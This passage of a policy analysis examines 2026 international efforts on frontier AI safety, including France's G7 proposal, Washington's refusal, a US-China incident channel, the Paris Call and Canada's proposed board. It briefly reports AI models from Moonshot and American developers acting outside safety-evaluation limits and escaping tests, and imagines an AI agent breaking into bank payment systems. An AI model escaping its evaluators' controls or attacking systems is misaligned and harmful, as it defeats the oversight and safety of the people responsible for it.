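A treaty isn't on the list because it would add little to an agreement that Congress had authorised. A treaty would add more if the two sides wanted to limit the AI that governments themselves build or use, for example in weapons. The United States has traditionally used treaties for arms control, and the Senate has insisted on voting on agreements that significantly limit American forces.

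## Working through the G7 and other forums, with or without Washington

The EU could agree on tests and incident reports with a group of governments rather than with the United States alone, and either include Washington from the start or let it join later. In 2026 France tried to include Washington through the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) in which the EU also takes part. By early November the attempt had stalled and other governments were making their own agreements.

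### What France proposed

The G7's presidency rotates every year, and the country that holds it sets the agenda. France held it in 2026 and wanted to discuss the dangers of AI, a topic that had become unpopular. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that the G7's 2025 statement on AI did not contain the word "safety".

In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers agreed to discuss AI safety and ways of assessing risk, according to To Pontiki's *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report. At the Evian summit in June, the leaders pledged to coordinate more closely on the risks of advanced AI. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that they also asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study its effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. OpenAI's chief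 executive, Sam Altman, told the meeting that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails for AI, according to Newsday. France could therefore point to a pledge that the United States had joined and to support from a leading American developer.

Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for digital affairs, then proposed a high-level G7 working group. It would test the most advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. She held two ministerial meetings, in September and October, to win commitments from the other members, according to UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), which summarises the same Politico report. (Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* calls the October meeting the ministers' first since May, so the September one may have been informal.)

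The October meeting took place online on the 20th, and the United States attended. France, as the G7's president, then published a statement, which 春夏冬 (2026) describes in detail in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*. The statement covers both dangerous behaviour unintended by developers, including loss of control, and deliberate misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The ministers also discussed what developers could do at every stage of a model's development, including before release.

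In that statement, the high-level group has a more modest job than the one Le Hénanff described. It would coordinate the G7's existing channels, particularly when something serious happened quickly and affected several sectors at once. There are four of these channels:

- a working group on digital policy and technology;
- a working group of national cybersecurity agencies;
- a group of cyber experts from financial supervisors, including finance ministries and central banks;
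- the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' side of the G7.

If an AI agent got into the payment systems of several banks and nobody knew whose model was running it, all four groups would have a reason to act. A high-level group could make sure that they worked from the same facts and that only one of them called the developers.

France presented the group as one option that the ministers had been able to consider. The other governments had not approved the French statement as a joint text, so Jiji Press overstated the outcome when it reported that the G7 had "agreed to strengthen cooperation" on AI safety.

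### Why Washington declined

On 4 November Le Hénanff told the French Senate that her initiative had not succeeded because the United States wanted to follow its own approach. She said Washington was not ready to join the other six countries in a statement and had asked them to wait for the results of its assessment. An anonymous White House official told Politico that the French had proposed a vaguely defined body and that the administration feared unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed to the Super Intelligence Force as the American way of bringing government and industry together.

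The American complaint has some merit. The G7 already has four groups in this area, and the French statement also mentions the international network of AI institutes, several standards bodies, an OECD working group and the reporting system for the Hiroshima code. The statement didn't specify who would sit in a new group or what it could decide. But the United States could have proposed a clearer mandate, and as far as is publicly known it did not, which suggests that vagueness wasn't its only objection.

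The request to wait matters more, because by waiting France would have lost control of its proposal as well as a few months. The assessment Le Hénanff mentioned may be the Force's work, which is due to end on 12 February 2027. By then the United States will hold the G7 presidency, and an American official will decide whether the proposal goes on the agenda.

Le Hénanff proposed restarting the talks in December. France hosted a G7 meeting about AI on 4 December, but its topic was competition and the key inputs for AI, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The French presidency ends on 31 December, so even a quick restart would leave little time to agree on a group. In the meantime, Le Hénanff said, France would pursue the subject in Europe with the help of its evaluation institute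 INESIA and the research institute Inria.

Less than a week after her Senate hearing, the United States did join a G7 declaration that mentions AI risks. France Diplomatie's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers Meeting in Paris* (2026), from the meeting on 9 and 10 November, names the United States among its authors. Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026) reports that the ministers warned that malicious actors could use AI for cyberattacks and crime, and called for stronger security in AI governance. Washington will therefore still sign a general warning about criminals and hackers with its allies, although it rejected a proposed group that would have tested models and shared information about incidents.

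### Washington at the UN, in New Delhi and with China

The Trump administration has opposed global regulation of AI but has joined some international talks about it. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. He repeated this at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, but the United States endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration.

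The summer's incidents did not change this position much. In September 2026 Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this even with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. *Рубио привёз на G7 повестку Трампа* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio arrived at the G7 meeting in Paris in November promising to promote "real accountability" at the UN and an innovation agenda for "super intelligence". The official French programme for the meeting listed AI safety.

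Washington was more flexible with Beijing. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", so the two sides didn't need to agree on a name before starting.

Washington and Beijing had practical reasons to talk. In *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published by the German Marshall Fund two days before the announcement, Dylan Welch notes that a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot had acted outside the limits of a safety evaluation, as American models had. Welch expected little from the summit but argued that the two governments should build channels before the risks became harder to ignore.

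Europeans can reasonably find it odd that the United States has announced an incident channel with China, its main rival, but not with the EU. One explanation is that rivals need such a channel more. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese network, Chinese officers might suspect the US government, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. American and European security agencies already talk every day, though the AI Office isn't part of those contacts.

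The channel with China also weakens the American objection to the French group. The administration has accepted a standing arrangement with China for AI incidents, so it can't easily argue that a similar one with allies would be pointless. **The administration seems to accept cooperation on AI risk when few parties are involved, the president can present the result as his own, and no foreign regulator gains a say over American companies.** The EU can meet the first two conditions fairly easily, and can partly meet the third by keeping incident warnings separate from enforcement of the AI Act.

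### The call by 21 countries

On 22 September, the day before the Security Council discussed AI, the Dutch government published a call to control frontier models. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries signed it, as did the European Commission. The signatories include German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney, von der Leyen and the prime ministers of Norway, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

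They made three demands:

- **Companies** should test models before release, with testing mandatory, and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional bodies** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region get expert advice.
- **UN members** should consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

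The third demand goes well beyond anything the EU and the United States have discussed. A body that verified compliance would need access to models, most of which are in the United States. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India didn't sign the call. It is therefore stronger evidence that middle-sized powers want these measures than that they can get them.

### The Paris Call

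President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, and this time companies signed as well as governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. (The Japanese developer Sakana AI appears only on the Canadian one.)

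According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions on the Paris Call, but the United States did not sign it, and neither did Google, Meta or China. The European Commission isn't on either list of signatories, and only three of the EU's 27 member states are.

In the most useful commitment, developers promise to build "fail-safe mechanisms" that can stop a model within their control, "including during training and internal use". An AI Office official can now ask OpenAI and Anthropic what they have built to keep this promise, without first settling whether the AI Act covers models still in testing. In the United States, the FTC could treat a false promise as deception.

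The signatories also agree to publish the findings of their evaluations in a standard format, leaving out sensitive parts, and to create a shared public collection that could include test methods and results. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, which engineers at American companies could use, though a promise by France or Canada can't stop an American employer from suing them.

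The French AI safety group CeSIA says the declaration lacks teeth, and the text supports that criticism. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories see value in aligning how they classify incidents and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". As Stanciuc points out, the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. It also sets no deadlines or penalties, and assigns no one to check whether promises are kept.

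Companies may have signed the Paris Call partly because it requires so little of them. Even so, it includes a public commitment on internal use from two developers whose models have escaped from tests. The White House Accord covers similar topics but was written for an American audience. The Paris Call should be a starting point for negotiating a more precise agreement.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

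Canada has proposed a permanent international body, the Technology Stability Board. The civil society groups whose open letter Uuk summarises have asked the EU to support it.

The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which G20 governments created in 2009 after the financial crisis and which Carney chaired for seven years. The board brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the main economies. They agree on standards, review how well each country applies them and watch for cross-border risks. The standards aren't legally binding, and each country applies them through its own law.

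If Canada's board worked the same way, it would suit AI better than a treaty, because governments could set it up quickly and update its standards often. But financial supervisors can order banks to follow the standards they agree on, and no US federal agency has such power over AI developers. A board without the United States would also have to ask American companies for most of its information. At first, the board would probably be most useful as a secretariat for comparing incidents and test results. The Paris Call's signatories have recognised that this work is valuable but haven't assigned it to anyone.

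### Who has joined what

| Initiative in 2026 | Participants | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Call for control of frontier AI, 22 September | 21 countries and the European Commission | Did not sign |
| Dialogue and incident channel, 25 September | United States and China | Agreed to both |
| G7 presidency's statement, 20 October | France, as president | Attended, but refused a joint statement |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Nine governments and about ten companies | Attended, but did not sign |
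| G7 foreign ministers' declaration, 10 November | The G7 countries and the EU | Joined |

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway joined both the September call and the Paris Call. Germany and the Commission joined only the September call, while France, Japan and the United Kingdom joined only the Paris Call. Europeans haven't yet agreed on a common position among themselves, so they can't blame Washington alone for the lack of one.

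### The presidencies of 2027

In 2027 the United States will chair the G7, and the United Kingdom will chair the G20, a larger group that includes China, India and the EU. Virkkunen has said the Commission will pursue global rules through both groups and the UN.

An American presidency of the G7 probably rules out an agreement on regulation, since the chair controls the agenda and any member can block a joint statement. But Rubio's agenda leaves room for talks on cyberattacks, and a host usually wants something to announce. The EU could suggest an incident channel among the G7 countries and let Trump present it as an American idea.

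The British plan is more ambitious and less clear. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree on an AI "pact" in Manchester in November 2027. The enikos.gr article *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, another Greek account of Politico's reporting, lists his four principles as human control, openness about what laboratories discover, independent verification of how developers manage risk, and making the most of AI's benefits. It describes a first stage of technical standards that companies would largely police themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come second, and the United States, China or both would probably resist it.

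Burnham takes over the G20 presidency from Trump at the Miami summit this month. Officials don't expect the summit to include a separate session on technology. Jonathan Black, a former British G20 negotiator, says the meetings in December or January and in March usually settle what leaders will try to agree at the summit, so the EU should offer Burnham wording by March. Burnham has told members of parliament that waiting until November 2027 to agree on safeguards would be too late, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to sign the pact in Manchester that month.

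### Waiting for Washington

The best argument for waiting is that an agreement without the United States would leave out the government closest to most of the leading developers. The Force may recommend mandatory incident reports within three months. If European governments settle their own reporting form and definitions first, American officials may refuse to use them simply because they had no part in writing them.

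The main risk is that the wait could go on indefinitely, since nobody in Washington has promised an answer by a particular date. Wiles can extend the Force's term, the Force can recommend nothing, and Trump stays in office until January 2029. Meanwhile, a European hospital could suffer an attack that a shared warning would have prevented.

It makes sense to wait until February for anything that needs American agreement, but not for anything the other governments can do themselves.

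### Going ahead and leaving a seat open

The other G7 countries and the EU could also start without the United States and let it join at any time. The Paris Call is the best argument for this approach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although their own government didn't, and three more governments appeared on the list within a day. The group also has useful capabilities, since Britain's AI Security Institute is better funded than its US counterpart, CAISI, and the EU's AI Office can compel developers to answer questions.

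The main risk is that these forums produce more declarations with no practical effect. American companies may also withdraw if their government objects, just as Anthropic kept a new model from British testers in September. If America's allies met without the US, Trump might see them as a bloc against American technology, especially if they called for a new global regulator.

A seat is only open if an American official could take it without a difficult political decision. The group would therefore:

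- send drafts to Washington and invite American scientists to technical meetings, without giving the United States a veto;
- let one agency join one activity, so that CAISSI could take part in a test without the White House endorsing a declaration;
- write about "frontier models" where it can, because federal agencies have orders not to use the term "artificial intelligence";
- leave out the idea of a global regulator, which those who support it can pursue at the UN.

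Incident reporting is the best subject to start with. The German Marshall Fund lists transparency about AI incidents among the topics with broad support from both American parties and from other governments. The EU, Britain, Canada and Japan could agree on a common incident form and a list of duty officers by March. They could hold the first drill with the US entry on the list left blank, and Washington could join later just by adding a telephone number.

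### Relying on market power

The EU could instead focus on enforcing the AI Act against American companies and spend little time on forums. The best argument for this is that the Act, unlike the Paris Call, is legally binding, and it applies to Google and Meta whether or not they sign declarations. If companies change their practices worldwide, people in Canada and Japan also benefit.

The main risk is that Trump responds to a fine with tariffs or that a developer keeps its best model out of Europe. The AI Act also covers only companies that want to sell in the EU, so a warning about a Chinese model that was never on sale there would have to come from another government.

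The EU's own record weakens its threats a little. Mitk's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ* (2026), an Armenian account of a report from Brussels, says that 16 member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming a national authority under the Act. In November, six still had not chosen one, and ten had chosen one only provisionally. The delay matters less for frontier models, which the AI Office supervises itself. But Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, is right that governments that miss their own deadlines are less credible when they talk about Europe's AI ambitions.

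### Which strategy fits the EU

The EU should work with other governments even if Washington stays out, let it join later, and use the AI Act to get information that companies won't volunteer. Companies are more likely to fill in a common incident form if the AI Office could demand the same facts anyway. Other governments' involvement also makes enforcement look less like a dispute between Brussels and Washington. If testers in Britain and Japan had found the same fault in a model, the White House would find it harder to call a European order protectionist.

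The Commission should first ask the Council for approval to join the Paris Call. Joining would demand little of the EU, since the AI Act already requires more than the declaration does. It would also put the Commission in the same group as Britain and Japan. The Commission should then propose the incident form as the declaration's first practical result.

Two events should change this plan. If the Force recommends a reporting duty in February and Trump supports it, the EU should offer to redraft the form with American officials, even if that delays the form by a few months. If the White House instead tells American companies to stop working with the group, the EU will have to rely on the AI Act to get information from those companies, and the other governments will have to rely on whatever the AI Office can lawfully share.
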